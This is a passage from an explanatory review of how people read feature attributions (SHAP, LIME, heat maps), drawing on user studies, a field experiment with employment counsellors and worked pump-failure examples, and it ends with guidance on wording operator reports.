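An engineer who reads "serviced this quarter, +7.5 points" could conclude that servicing harms pumps, which is false for this fleet. Researchers studying how people read such explanations have mostly measured smaller mistakes, such as drawing conclusions about the model that the explanation doesn't support.

### Plausibility and fidelity

An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing. It can be plausible without having fidelity, and it can have fidelity without being plausible.

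Suppose a model that predicts pump failures relies mainly on which technician filed the last inspection, because one technician looks after the oldest pumps, but faulty explanation software lists vibration, temperature and seal wear. An engineer would find this list convincing because all three are familiar signs of trouble, yet changing them would barely change the model's score. Developers can also produce such lists on purpose. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, by Xuan, Small and colleagues, describes work by Lakkaraju and Bastani, who built explanations that hid a model's unfairness and tested whether users would then believe the model was fair.

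Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024) describe the opposite case in *Why is “Problems” Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*. They trained simple models to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. The word "problems" predicted a positive review, and in reviews of car products "fit" predicted a negative one. Both look like errors, but they describe the models correctly, and the patterns also hold in new reviews. Satisfied buyers write "no more problems", and buyers tend to mention fit when a part doesn't fit.

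If a list of top features matches an operator's expectations, that is weak evidence that the list is faithful to the model, because unfaithful lists often look sensible too. Suppose half of a tool's lists are faithful, and engineers find 90% of the faithful lists sensible but also 80% of the unfaithful ones. If a list looks sensible, the chance that it is faithful then rises only from 50% to 53%.

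A plausible attribution can be weak evidence for the prediction. Suppose every pump with high vibration, high temperature and a recent service gets the same score of 54% and the same three reasons. However sensible the reasons look, they cannot separate the pumps that will fail from those that won't. An engineer can use the list to spot a bad prediction, but this relies on useful evidence from elsewhere, such as knowing that a vibration sensor came loose yesterday.

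People can also find reasons for attributions that are random. Qu and colleagues cite an experiment by Schuff and colleagues, who highlighted random words in reviews as if they were predictive. Participants made up reasons why those words mattered.

### What 200 people read into four formats

Xuan and colleagues tested what people read into correct explanations. They recruited 200 people in the UK, 79% of whom reported negligible or no knowledge of machine learning. The models rated a person's risk of a chronic disease as high or low from measurements such as glucose, age and body mass index (BMI). About half the participants saw explanations of a logistic regression and the rest saw explanations of a decision tree. Both models are simple enough to check directly, so unfaithful explanations could not account for any misreading.

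Each participant saw four formats in random order and judged two statements about each as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of the two statements true or false.

| Format | What it shows | Correct on the settled statement | Open statement | Recognised it as open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | Bar chart of how much the model relies on each feature overall | 68% | Raising two features would raise the predicted risk | About 20% |
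| Decision surface | Map of how the prediction changes with two features | 85% | These two features influence this result most | About 24% |
| Counterfactual | A change in two features that would give a low-risk prediction | 53% | These two features influence this result most | 39% |
| Model architecture | The equation or the tree itself | 50% | The combined effect of two features, or which feature matters most | About 27% |

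The approximate figures are converted from the study's regression estimates. Random guessing among three answers would be right 33% of the time, so participants did worse than guessing on the open statements for three of the formats. This may be partly because they were generally reluctant to answer "cannot infer". They chose it fewer than two times on average, although it was the right answer to four of the eight statements.

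The decision surface and the counterfactual are the fairest formats to compare, because their open statements were the same. Participants understood the decision surface much better, but they were also more likely to assume that the two features it showed were the most important. Xuan and colleagues conclude more generally that formats that are easier to understand are also more misleading. The model architecture doesn't fit that pattern well. Participants found it hard to understand, but they didn't clearly recognise its limits more often than the bar chart's.

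Participants who misread the bar chart were more confident in their answers than those who recognised what it left out. The statement that could not be judged from the chart was also one that many people would believe anyway, for example that a higher BMI raises the predicted risk of diabetes. The chart did not show whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction, so participants must have got this belief from somewhere else.

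This experiment measured a weaker error than a causal misreading, because its statements were about the model's predictions and the features behind them. A participant could get one wrong without believing anything false about the disease. The pump report, unlike the bar chart, also gives a direction for each feature. But a signed attribution still doesn't show what would happen if the feature increased, and most participants in the experiments by Collaris and colleagues missed that too.

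### Features that predict well but look wrong

When a faithful list of top features looks odd, readers have to decide whether they or the model are mistaken. Qu and colleagues showed 300 online participants words that predicted a review's sentiment well but seemed neutral or seemed to suggest the opposite sentiment. For each word, participants judged whether it signaled a positive or negative review and described how reviewers might use it. They also said whether an AI system should treat the word as strong evidence, and the correct answer was always yes.

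Fifty participants had no help and did no better than guessing. They judged the direction correctly 50% of the time, and they both got the direction right and accepted the word as strong evidence in only 25% of cases.

Another group saw a pie chart showing how many reviews containing the word were positive and how many were negative. They did better on both judgements but were not clearly better at describing how reviewers use the word. They didn't find the system more understandable or trustworthy than the group without help did. Qu and colleagues warn that numbers alone may lead people to accept a feature without understanding why it is predictive.

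Example reviews and common phrases gave participants the missing context. The word "minutes", for instance, is a good sign in reviews of car products, where buyers write that a part "installs in minutes", but a bad sign in reviews of pet products, where buyers write that something broke within minutes. Participants did best with the pie chart and either examples or phrases.

A signed attribution gives a direction and a strength but, like the pie chart, no reason. In the pump report, the +7.5 points for a recent service are correct but odd. An engineer could dismiss them as a software error, or accept them and invent a reason, such as careless servicing. The crews could supply the real reason, which is that they mostly service worn pumps.

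The experiment tested whether people understood why a word is predictive, not whether they mistook it for a cause. Few people would think that adding "problems" to a review makes the buyer happier, but it is much more tempting to read a predictive feature as a cause when the model makes predictions about pumps or patients.

### Employment counsellors and college graduates

*The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment that shows what can happen when an explanation conflicts with what professionals believe. It took place at a public employment service in the European Union, where counsellors assess each newly registered person's risk of staying unemployed for a year or more. From October 2019 to June 2020, counsellors at six job centres saw a model's risk score and its rating of low, medium or high. They could keep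 or replace the rating, and then reported their confidence on a scale from 1 to 5.

The researchers randomly assigned three centres, with 79 counsellors, to see the score, the rating and six SHAP features. The other three, with 77 counsellors, saw only the score and rating. For a high rating, the six features were those that raised the risk most. In December 2021, the researchers collected data on who had stayed unemployed.

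To find out what counsellors already believed, the researchers looked at how the group without SHAP changed the model's ratings. These counsellors tended to lower the ratings of college graduates, while the model tended to associate a college education with higher risk. College education was the only feature on which the two clearly conflicted.

The main analysis covers 5,728 cases that the model rated high. Counsellors who saw SHAP were 3.5 percentage points less accurate than those who didn't when college education was not among the six features, and 13.9 points less accurate when it was. The conflicting feature was therefore associated with a further loss of 10.4 points. For the group without SHAP, the researchers worked out which features the list would have shown.

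Most of that loss came from cases where counsellors changed the rating. When college education was on the list, seeing SHAP was associated with confidence about 0.17 points higher among counsellors who kept the rating and about 0.06 points lower among those who changed it. These breakdowns are less reliable than the main result, because seeing the list may have affected which ratings counsellors changed.

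Wan and colleagues propose that counsellors read the list as a set of causes. A line implying that college education causes long-term unemployment contradicts their beliefs, so it draws their attention away from other relevant features. The researchers call this causal over-attribution.

The researchers did not measure this mechanism. They did not ask the counsellors what they thought caused unemployment, but inferred their beliefs from the decisions of the group as a whole. A counsellor could also have seen college education on the list, decided that the model must be faulty and overridden a correct rating without thinking about causes. With only three centres in each group, differences in how the centres treated graduates could also explain some of the gap.

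The result may also be specific to the period, since many of these people were looking for work during the pandemic. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that counsellors' beliefs can contain useful information that the model lacks, in which case a conflict could improve decisions.

In an earlier paper on the same experiment, *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022) looked at agreement instead of conflict. They identified the seven features that best predicted counsellors' final ratings, then compared cases where at least four of these appeared among the six SHAP features with cases where none did. The effect of seeing SHAP on confidence was 0.28 points more positive when at least four appeared than when none did. The difference was only 0.03 points when the comparison group was cases where up to two appeared.

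This supports the idea that a list's effect on confidence depends on how well it matches people's expectations. However, counsellors had seen the model's rating before making their own, so the seven features partly reflect the model. The paper argues that readers easily mistake an explanation of the algorithm for an account of a real-world process. Its data cover only confidence, so they cannot show that counsellors made this mistake or that their confidence was misplaced.

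### Experts and novices in machine learning

Training in machine learning changes how people read SHAP, but it doesn't prevent every mistake. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists explore a model of Titanic survival. Participants thought aloud as they worked with SHAP plots, then answered ten questions about the data and the model.

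Novices tended to treat SHAP's output as true and come up with stories to explain it. One reasoned that passengers with expensive tickets survived because their part of the ship probably had more lifeboats. Another suggested that older passengers hadn't made it onto the lifeboats. SHAP showed only how ticket price and age affected the model's prediction, and the participants added the explanations about lifeboats themselves. A third novice remembered a plot as showing that men were more likely to survive, and then found a passenger who seemed to confirm it, although women survived far more often.

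Experts started from their own hypotheses and used SHAP mainly to check them. Many asked how the software calculated the values, and some ignored the plots and wrote their own code. But several blamed SHAP for problems that came from the data or the model. Only two clearly separated these problems from SHAP and saw that the plots could help reveal them.

Novices averaged 80.9% on the questions and experts 74.2%. With groups this small, the difference could easily be due to chance. Naqvi and colleagues attribute the difference to novices studying the plots closely while experts skimmed them.

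The lifeboat stories are examples of causal reading, but the researchers did not count how many participants made such claims or test whether participants believed what they said. The novices were also data scientists, most participants had graduate degrees, and the disaster is so famous that participants could have come up with a story without the attributions. Operators usually know less about machine learning than these novices but more about the cases they handle, so neither group closely resembles them.

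### Claims in business research

Researchers make similar mistakes in published papers. Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME to explain a model. They judged that 42% of the papers clearly used the explanations to draw conclusions about the data and not just the model. Another 15% used ambiguous wording.

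Top journals published 76% of the clear cases and 73% of all the papers in the review, so papers in those journals were about as likely as the others to contain this mistake.

Some papers said that a positive SHAP value means a feature has a positive effect on the outcome. Others ranked features by their importance to the outcome, or recommended that policy makers increase the features with the highest values. A typical claim was that increasing the top three features would increase the outcome.

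Ragodos and colleagues show how the first kind of claim can go wrong, using simulated loan applications for which they know the true effects. One applicant had no late payments in the past two years, compared with an average of 12. Late payments got the largest positive attribution because having none helped his application. A researcher who took the positive sign as the direction of the effect would wrongly conclude that late payments help people get loans.

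The paper tests whether SHAP attributions have the right sign and counts such cases as errors, although the attribution is correct by SHAP's definition. Dividing each attribution by the feature's distance from its average brought the results closer to the true effects but did not solve the problem.

The review is the most direct evidence that trained readers draw conclusions about the world from statements about a model. It doesn't give a rate of causal misreading, because the 42% includes papers that claimed only an association in the data. Papers that recommend increasing a feature assume that it is a cause, but Ragodos and colleagues do not count those papers separately. They advise researchers to use SHAP and LIME to suggest hypotheses about the data, then test those hypotheses by other means.

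## Whether attributions improve operators' decisions

Researchers test whether attributions help or harm decisions by comparing the decisions people make when they see a model's predictions with and without attributions. In recent experiments, attributions sometimes made people more confident or improved their understanding of the model, but rarely made their decisions more accurate.

### Following correct predictions and rejecting wrong ones

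A useful explanation helps operators follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Researchers call this appropriate reliance, as opposed to over-reliance (following wrong predictions) and under-reliance (rejecting correct ones).

Suppose a model recommends stopping or running each of 100 pumps, and 80 of its recommendations are correct. The table gives invented results for an engineer who works in four different ways.

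| | Correct recommendations followed (of 80) | Wrong recommendations followed (of 20) | Right decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 64 | 10 | 74 |
| Explanation that makes the engineer agree more often | 72 | 18 | 74 |
| Explanation that exposes errors | 72 | 6 | 86 |
| Always following the model | 80 | 20 | 80 |

The explanation in the second row leaves the number of right decisions at 74 but raises over-reliance from 50% to 90%. The engineer agrees with the model on 90 pumps instead of 74 and would probably report trusting it more. With the explanation in the third row, the engineer agrees on only 78 pumps but makes 12 more right decisions. A survey about trust could therefore favour the less useful explanation.

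Overall accuracy can mislead too, because it depends on how often the model is right:

$$\text{right decisions} = p\,a + (1-p)(1-o)$$

Here $p$ is the share of predictions that are correct, $a$ is the share of correct predictions that people follow, and $o$ is the share of wrong ones that they follow. Suppose a display raises both $a$ and $o$ by 20 points. If the model is right 80% of the time, people's accuracy rises by 12 points (0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 20). If researchers choose cases so that the model is right half the time, people's accuracy does not change. Researchers need to report $a$ and $o$ separately to show whether people became better at telling correct predictions from wrong ones.

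### Trust, reliance and confidence are different things

People who agree with a model may have reached the same answer on their own, so counting how often they agree doesn't measure reliance well. Papantonis and Belle (2025), in *Why not both?*, therefore asked participants for two answers. Participants first guessed whether a person earned more than $100,000 a year, then saw a model's prediction and could change their guess. After each final answer, they rated their reliance on the model and their trust in its prediction from 1 to 7.

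When participants switched to the model's answer, their reliance ratings were 66% higher than in other trials, but their trust ratings were only 8% higher. People can follow a prediction without much trust in it, for example because they have no better idea. Participants rated their reliance below 3 in 29% of the trials where they agreed with the model.

Participants who saw only predictions did much worse when tested on how the model worked than those who also saw SHAP charts, but they did not rate their own understanding clearly lower.

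People may not distinguish the concepts that researchers ask them to rate. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, showed 418 people in the UK a model's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Each assessment included a melanoma score, a reliability score and a heat map. Participants rated their trust in each prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. The correlations between these ratings ranged from 0.87 to 0.93.

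The experiment mainly tested whether telling people about a model's limitations brings their trust closer to its actual performance. One group saw no example predictions beforehand. Another saw a confident example and an unconfident one, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photo could change the prediction a lot. The warned group's combined rating of trust and trustworthiness was higher, averaging about 73% compared with 67% for the group without examples.

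The warning may not have caused the difference, because the two groups also differed in whether they saw examples. A third group saw a confident and an unconfident example without the warning, and its ratings did not clearly differ from those of the warned group. Participants never learned which predictions were correct, and this may be why their ratings did not become more accurate over the 15 cases. Ventura and colleagues did not ask them to decide anything about the lesions, so the experiment cannot show whether the warning would have reduced over-reliance.

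### Eight kinds of Shapley list in risk reviews

The study with fraud analysts shows that people's confidence in their own decisions is another poor measure of accuracy. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, five of them professional fraud analysts. Most participants had at least moderate knowledge of machine learning, and 25 already knew about Shapley values. The cases came from five datasets on card fraud, two kinds of credit, income and health risks in pregnancy.

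For each case, participants chose "risk" or "no risk", rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and called the explanation clear or confusing. The screen always had the same layout, but the attributions came from one of eight versions of the Shapley value. Some cases had no explanation. The researchers estimated the effect of each version, allowing for differences between participants and in case difficulty.

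The table gives these effects as odds ratios. For accuracy and confidence, a ratio of 1 means no difference from having no explanation. For clarity, it means no difference from the average explanation.

| How the version fills in absent features | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Average values | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Random values across each feature's range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
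| Values from random cases (marginal) | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Each value from a separate random case (joint-marginal) | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Values from similar cases (conditional) | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Values from an altered case with a different prediction | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Values from cases with a particular range of scores | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

No version reliably changed accuracy. The versions that use average values, similar cases and an altered case each multiplied the odds of a higher confidence rating by about 1.5 to 1.6. The last version in the table multiplied them by 1.30, which also just passes the usual significance threshold, judging by its published standard error.

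The accuracy estimates are too imprecise to rule out useful or harmful effects. If people were right 80% of the time without an explanation, the results would be compatible with an accuracy of about 77% to 87% with the joint-marginal version and about 68% to 81% with the marginal version. The explanations did not save time, and the version that uses zeros made a typical review about 16% longer.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that higher confidence without higher accuracy creates a risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's advice uncritically. An analyst who feels sure has less reason to look up another record or ask a colleague. The published results don't include how often people followed wrong predictions with and without an explanation, so they don't measure over-reliance directly. The odds of a correct decision fell by about four-fifths for each unit of error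 in the model's score. This may be because people followed the model's mistakes, or because cases that are hard for the model are also hard for people.

The study also tested whether standard measures of explanation quality predict how people respond. The version that uses zeros did best on a deletion test, and the last version in the table did best on an insertion test, but participants found these two the least clear. Across all cases, none of the measures, including stability under small input changes, was associated with higher clarity or confidence.

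Sparser attributions, meaning those concentrated in fewer features, were even associated with lower confidence. The screen showed four features in every version, so the sparse versions did not give participants a shorter list to read, although designers often assume that sparse explanations are easier to use. Measures of fidelity are still useful for finding faults in the software, but they do not show whether analysts will understand the list.

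Five analysts are too few to show whether professionals respond differently. The field experiment with employment counsellors is better evidence. The counsellors were less accurate with SHAP features than without them on cases that the model rated high.

### Random, partly correct and fully correct explanations

People may respond to the presence of an explanation regardless of its content. To test for this, researchers can give some participants a placebo, such as random attributions. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) reports an early experiment with a placebo group. Attributions helped people only marginally and sometimes led to worse decisions.

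Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested explanations that were wrong to different degrees. They generated line charts that wandered at random and added a peak or a valley at a random place in each. A simulated AI put charts with an added peak in class A and those with an added valley in class B. The rest of the line had bumps of similar size, so people needed help to find the added peak or valley. A heat map marked the part of the chart that the AI had supposedly used.

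One group of participants saw the heat map in the right place. For three other groups, the researchers shifted it sideways so that it overlapped the right place by 85%, 70% or 55%. The 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, predicted the AI's answer for 20 charts with feedback and then for 20 without. The table shows their results on the second set, where random guessing would be right half the time.

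| Overlap of the heat map | Correct predictions of the AI's answer | Participants who could describe the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy fell by 6.6 points between 100% and 85%, but this result was inconclusive because the 95% interval runs from a fall of 14.8 points to a rise of 1.7. It fell a further 8.1 points between 85% and 70%, which was statistically significant. Between 70% and 55% there was no significant fall, and the researchers could rule out a fall of 10 points or more.

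Baer and colleagues interpret this as a threshold between 100% and 70%. But a steady decline would look much the same, because participants at 70% were already close to guessing and could hardly do worse.

Scores also varied widely between participants. With fully correct heat maps, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 80% of the AI's answers, while many others stayed near 50%. In the two groups with the least accurate heat maps, nobody scored above 75%. Errors in the heat maps mainly reduced the number of people who learned to predict the AI at all.

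Even a fully correct heat map was not enough for many participants. It showed them where to look, but they still had to work out that peaks meant one class and valleys the other. Only 12 of the 23 best performers could describe this rule. A correct list of top features likewise leaves the engineer to work out how vibration affects the score.

Many participants did not realise how little they had learned. In the 70% group, 40% still agreed that they understood how the AI worked, as did 37% in the 55% group, compared with 59% in the group with correct heat maps. Self-ratings correlated weakly to moderately with performance when the heat maps were correct, and in most cases hardly at all when they were not. Asking users whether they understand a model is therefore least informative when its explanations are wrong.

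The experiment measured how well people could predict the AI, not whether they made better decisions with its help. Every group saw a heat map, so the results cannot show whether a misplaced heat map is worse than none. The percentages measure overlap on a chart and have no direct equivalent for a list of top features.

### Adding attributions to a confidence score

Showing a prediction's confidence is usually easier than explaining the prediction, so attributions need to add something beyond confidence. Papantonis and Belle tested whether they do by comparing four groups. The first saw only the model's prediction, and the second also saw its probability. The third also saw how often the model correctly identified people in each income group. The fourth saw all of this plus two SHAP charts, one for the case and one for the model as a whole.

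The abstract reports 120 participants, but the methods section reports 112. The results fit 112 better, since one reported score, 64.3%, is 18 out of 28, and 28 is a quarter of 112.

The model was right on 75% of the cases in the experiment, and participants were about as accurate on their own. With the model's help, all three groups that saw its confidence did significantly better than 75%. Adding SHAP charts did not improve accuracy further. Most of the benefit came when a participant was unsure and the model was confident.

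When both the participants and the model were confident, accuracy fell slightly after participants saw the model's answer, but the fall was significant only in the group with SHAP charts. Papantonis and Belle suggest that the charts and the high confidence together led to slight over-reliance on the model.

The SHAP charts did improve understanding of the model. In a final test, participants who had seen them were better at predicting the model's output and identifying which changes to a case would alter it. When asked which feature was most important for one person, 64.3% of these participants answered correctly, compared with nobody in the other groups. However, the other groups had never seen such information, and only the SHAP group had to pass a short quiz before starting, which may have selected more careful people.

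The test also included two questions about whether a prediction was wrong, which is closest to what an operator needs to know. The groups did about equally well on these. A better understanding of the model did not help participants catch its mistakes, although two questions are a weak test.

Papantonis and Belle review earlier experiments that also found little benefit from explanations. Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that seeing the model's confidence helped people judge how far to trust each prediction, but was not enough on its own to improve their decisions. Explanations in that study did not help people tell confident predictions from uncertain ones. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations brought no further improvement once people could see the model's confidence.

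The type of explanation can still affect decisions. *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reanalysed two experiments in which 242 people judged loan or job applications. Everyone saw the model's prediction and confidence. Some also saw feature attributions, and others saw general rules or a summary of how the model works.

When the model was right, people who saw the attributions made more correct decisions. The published coefficients imply that the share of correct decisions rose from about 49% to 59% when the model had low confidence and from about 73% to 81% when it had high confidence. The model's confidence therefore had a larger effect than the type of explanation.

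These figures cover only correct predictions, where being right is the same as agreeing with the model. An explanation that only made people more likely to agree with the model would produce the same increase. The comparison also has no group without explanations, so it cannot show whether attributions are better than no explanation.

*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, the small study of medical experts described earlier, explains the model's uncertainty instead of its prediction. Five experts judged nine images each. They first said how much they agreed with a prediction, then saw which parts of the image contributed most to the uncertainty and reported whether their confidence in the prediction had changed.

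The experts' confidence tended to rise for correct predictions and fall for wrong ones with high uncertainty scores. Results were mixed for wrong predictions with low scores. In four responses, the expert became more confident in the wrong prediction, each time explaining that the highlighted areas matched their own doubts. This match made the model's uncertainty seem reasonable to them, so they trusted its prediction more.

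The experts did not make a second decision, so the study cannot show whether these changes would have corrected any mistakes. Every expert also saw the explanation for every image, and some may have changed their minds simply because they looked at the image again.

### When explanations reduce over-reliance

Explanations have reduced over-reliance in some experiments, several of which Baer and colleagues cite. The reanalysis by Cau and Spano contains a partial example, in which participants are separated by their need for cognition, a measure of how much people enjoy effortful thinking. When the model was wrong and had low confidence, people with a low need for cognition copied its answer about 28% of the time if they saw general rules or a summary, but 11% if they saw attributions. For people with a high need for cognition, the rate rose from 17% to about 24%.

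Cau and Spano suggest that a concrete list discourages blind copying among less analytical people, while more analytical people use it to justify the wrong answer. They did not test either idea, and the result depends on only 133 decisions. The two groups' responses differed significantly (p = 0.041), but the reduction among less analytical people was not itself significant (p = 0.10).

The size of the effect is also doubtful. For people with a low need for cognition in the hiring task, the published coefficients imply a fall from about 81% to 62%, which are much higher rates than those in the text. The analysis leaves out wrong predictions made with high confidence, which people are more likely to believe.

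Another possible reason for the mixed results is the cost of checking. Suppose one in five of the model's recommendations to stop a pump is wrong, and an unnecessary stop costs $1,000. A check that caught every such mistake would save $200 per recommendation on average. If the check required taking the pump apart, at a cost of $2,000, the engineer would do better to accept the recommendation without checking.

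A list of top features can help an engineer find a cheaper check. If vibration is at the top, the engineer can spend $20 worth of time inspecting the vibration sensor. If a fifth of the wrong recommendations come from loose sensors, the inspection saves $40 on average, so it is worth doing even though it misses most of the mistakes.

Other lines on the list offer no such check. The engineer can confirm that crews serviced the pump this quarter, but this shows only that the input was correct. Some kinds of explanation include evidence for the answer. If a model answers a question about a manual and highlights the sentence it used, the reader can check the answer against that sentence. An attribution seldom allows this, because it describes only the model's calculation.

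Several experiments that Baer and colleagues review fit this account. In a bird-identification task, incorrect explanations lowered accuracy most among non-experts, who were less able to check them. In another image experiment, people often succeeded despite poor heat maps, probably because they could recognise the objects themselves. The experiment described earlier in which participants could not see the photos also fits, since another model checked the explanations against the photos for them. None of these experiments compared easy and difficult ways to check the same explanation, which would test the account more directly.

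Whether operators answer before or after seeing the model's advice may also matter. Ventura and colleagues cite work by Buçinca and colleagues in which people relied less on wrong advice if they had to commit to their own answer first. But participants in Papantonis and Belle's study also answered first, and those with SHAP charts still became slightly less accurate when both they and the model were confident.

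An explanation can also identify missing information. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* describes a model that wrongly predicted lung cancer in a 71-year-old man. Its uncertainty was high, and the explanation attributed about half of it to the feature "smoker", which the data recorded only as yes or no. An oncologist who saw this said they would need to know how much the man smoked. A doctor can ask the patient, and the answer would be new evidence about his risk.

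## What a report to an operator should state

The attributions for the pump at 54% are correct, but the way a report words them can still lead the engineer to the wrong decision.

### The pump report, rewritten

Suppose the software estimated the attributions by random sampling, with a standard error of 2 points each, and printed this:

> **Failure risk: 54%. High confidence.**
>
> - High vibration (+++)
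> - Servicing increases failure risk (++)
> - High temperature (+)

A better version uses the same results:

> The model estimates a **54% failure risk** for this pump, against a fleet average of 25.5%. Compared with the whole fleet, high vibration adds 16 points to the model's score, being serviced this quarter adds 7.5, and high temperature adds 5. The last two effects are too close to rank. Confidence in this list is high, meaning that vibration would almost certainly come first again if the software repeated the calculation. This confidence rating is not the chance that the pump will fail. The list does not show what would happen to the pump if you changed how often crews service it.

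Naming the fleet as the comparison matters most for the line about service. If the pump were compared with other recently serviced pumps, service would get an attribution of zero, so an engineer who assumed that comparison would misread the +7.5. The report uses points instead of plus signs so that the engineer can add up the attributions. The three attributions add up to the full 28.5-point gap between this pump and the fleet average, so the list is complete.

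The ranking test could not establish whether service or temperature ranked higher, and about one rerun in five would put temperature above service. An engineer who saw the order change could mistake this for a change in the pump.

An engineer who sees "high confidence" next to a risk score of 54% could think it means the pump is very likely to fail. The new label names the event it covers, but that may not be enough, since He and colleagues found that renaming a score hardly changed how people used it. The rewritten report therefore also moves the label away from the risk score and leaves out any percentage that the engineer could confuse with that score.

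The line about servicing could do the most harm. If the company stopped servicing its pumps because of it, the failure rate would rise from 25.5% to 30%. Sarpong and Commey list three claims from published applied papers that no standard attribution method supports without strong further assumptions:

- A feature caused the prediction.
- Raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the size of its attribution.
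- One feature matters more than another for the real-world process.

"Servicing increases failure risk" goes further than a claim about the prediction, because it describes pumps.

A team that adopts wording like this should test it on its own operators. For example, it could ask them whether the pump would be safer without the service. The correct answer is that the report doesn't show whether it would be.

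### What goes on the screen and what goes in the record

The rewritten report leaves out most of what a specialist would need to check it. That information belongs in a technical record, which the data team can keep with the model. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions, which also works as a template for this record. Items R1 to R3 cover the question, R4 to R7 the method, and R8 to R10 the evidence. The table applies them to the pump.

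| Item | On the engineer's screen | In the technical record |
|---|---|---|
| R1. Model and output | "Failure risk" | Model version, training data, and whether the output is a probability or log-odds |
| R2. Features and display | Plain names, signed points | Exact definitions, grouping and rounding |
| R3. Reference | "Compared with the whole fleet" | Which pumps, how many, and from what dates |
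| R4. Meaning of an absent feature | – | Values come from random pumps in the fleet |
| R5. Path or sampling design | – | Random orders of features, and how many |
| R6. Mathematical properties | – | Which ones hold, such as additivity, and which do not |
| R7. Approximation and uncertainty | "Too close to rank" | Standard errors of 2 points, random seeds |
| R8. Sanity checks | – | Whether the attributions change when the model's weights are random |
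| R9. Fidelity and stability | What the confidence label covers | Test scores, and the changes to the input that the tests used |
| R10. Known failure modes | "Does not show what would happen" if servicing changed | The full list, including the lack of data on wear |

Sarpong and Commey fit such a record for a credit-risk model into one paragraph. The model is a set of decision trees with 14 features, and TreeSHAP explains it by comparison with 1,000 training cases. The record includes an infidelity of 0.012 and a warning that income and debt-to-income ratio are correlated (0.71).

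The survey's example also has gaps that are easy to miss. R9 calls for measures of both fidelity and stability, but the example gives only a fidelity measure (infidelity). Under R7, it reports no sampling error because TreeSHAP is exact. However, the 1,000 reference cases are themselves a sample, and another 1,000 would give slightly different attributions. Under R10, it mentions correlated features but not causal misreading, which is in the survey's own table of failures.

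Sarpong and Commey offer the checklist to authors and reviewers as a proposal rather than an agreed standard. It has no item for confidence labels, so a team that shows a label should also report the event it refers to and the results of its calibration audit.

The record also helps when another tool gives a different result. Suppose an engineer asks why LIME attributes 15 points to service and SHAP only 7.5. Sarpong and Commey suggest first checking that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, then comparing their references and their treatment of absent features, and finally measuring the approximation error in each. The methods really disagree only if all of these match. Here, comparing the references would explain the difference.

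### Accuracy and brevity

How much detail to put on the screen is partly a question of what counts as an accurate explanation. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), propose that an explainable system should meet these principles:

- **Explanation:** it gives evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
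- **Meaningful:** the intended readers can understand them.
- **Explanation accuracy:** they correctly reflect how the system produced the output.
- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

Explanation accuracy is whether an explanation correctly describes the model's calculation. It is separate from decision accuracy, which is whether the output is right. "Servicing increases failure risk" is not an accurate explanation, because it doesn't describe the model's calculation.

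Phillips and colleagues accept that some audiences need a simpler explanation, because a fully detailed one can be too hard for them. Their example is a US weather alert, "Tornado Warning: Take Action!", which omits the reason for the warning so that a wide audience can act quickly. They add that a little more information may help when people have stopped responding to alerts.

### Caveats that nobody reads

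The rewritten pump report has more than six times as many words as the original, and busy engineers may skip the extra ones. Some evidence supports this objection. In the wine experiment by Wang and colleagues, showing the uncertainty of each attribution made people slower but not more accurate.

Designers can put some caveats in the list itself, where readers are less likely to miss them. "Compared with the whole fleet" adds only five words, and "Serviced this quarter" is shorter than the claim it replaces.

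A specific warning is also more useful than a general one. *Explainability + Trust*, a chapter in Google PAIR's design guide, compares two messages in a running app. One just tells the user to be careful on an evening run. The recommended one says that it is after 6pm and that the app's routes don't account for street lighting.

The equivalent for the pump would be "Crews mostly service worn pumps, and the model has no data on wear." This explains the odd line about service, and the engineer can then ask the crew whether the pump is worn. If vibration and temperature add the same amounts to the risk of worn and unworn pumps, the answer would change the estimate from 54% to 60% if the pump is worn, or to 30% if it is not. The software cannot work out this explanation from the attributions, so somebody who knows the plant has to write it.

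A report can also show some details only on request. Google PAIR advises explaining only what affects users' trust and decisions, and letting curious users open the rest. The engineer could click on "Serviced this quarter" to see the service record and the standard error. But people who have misunderstood a line have no reason to click on it, so any detail needed to prevent a serious mistake should be visible from the start.

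Operators may also want to ask questions. In 2021, Phillips and colleagues knew of no system that could hold a conversation about its explanations. Language models can now do this, but if the language model has only the attributions, the engineer still can't learn from it what servicing does to pumps.

Training is a good way to teach points that are the same in every report, such as the difference between raising a score and causing a failure. It could shorten the screen, but training alone is a weak safeguard. In the business papers that Ragodos and colleagues reviewed, many researchers treated attributions as facts about the world, even though they had more training than most operators will ever get.

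### Withholding weak explanations

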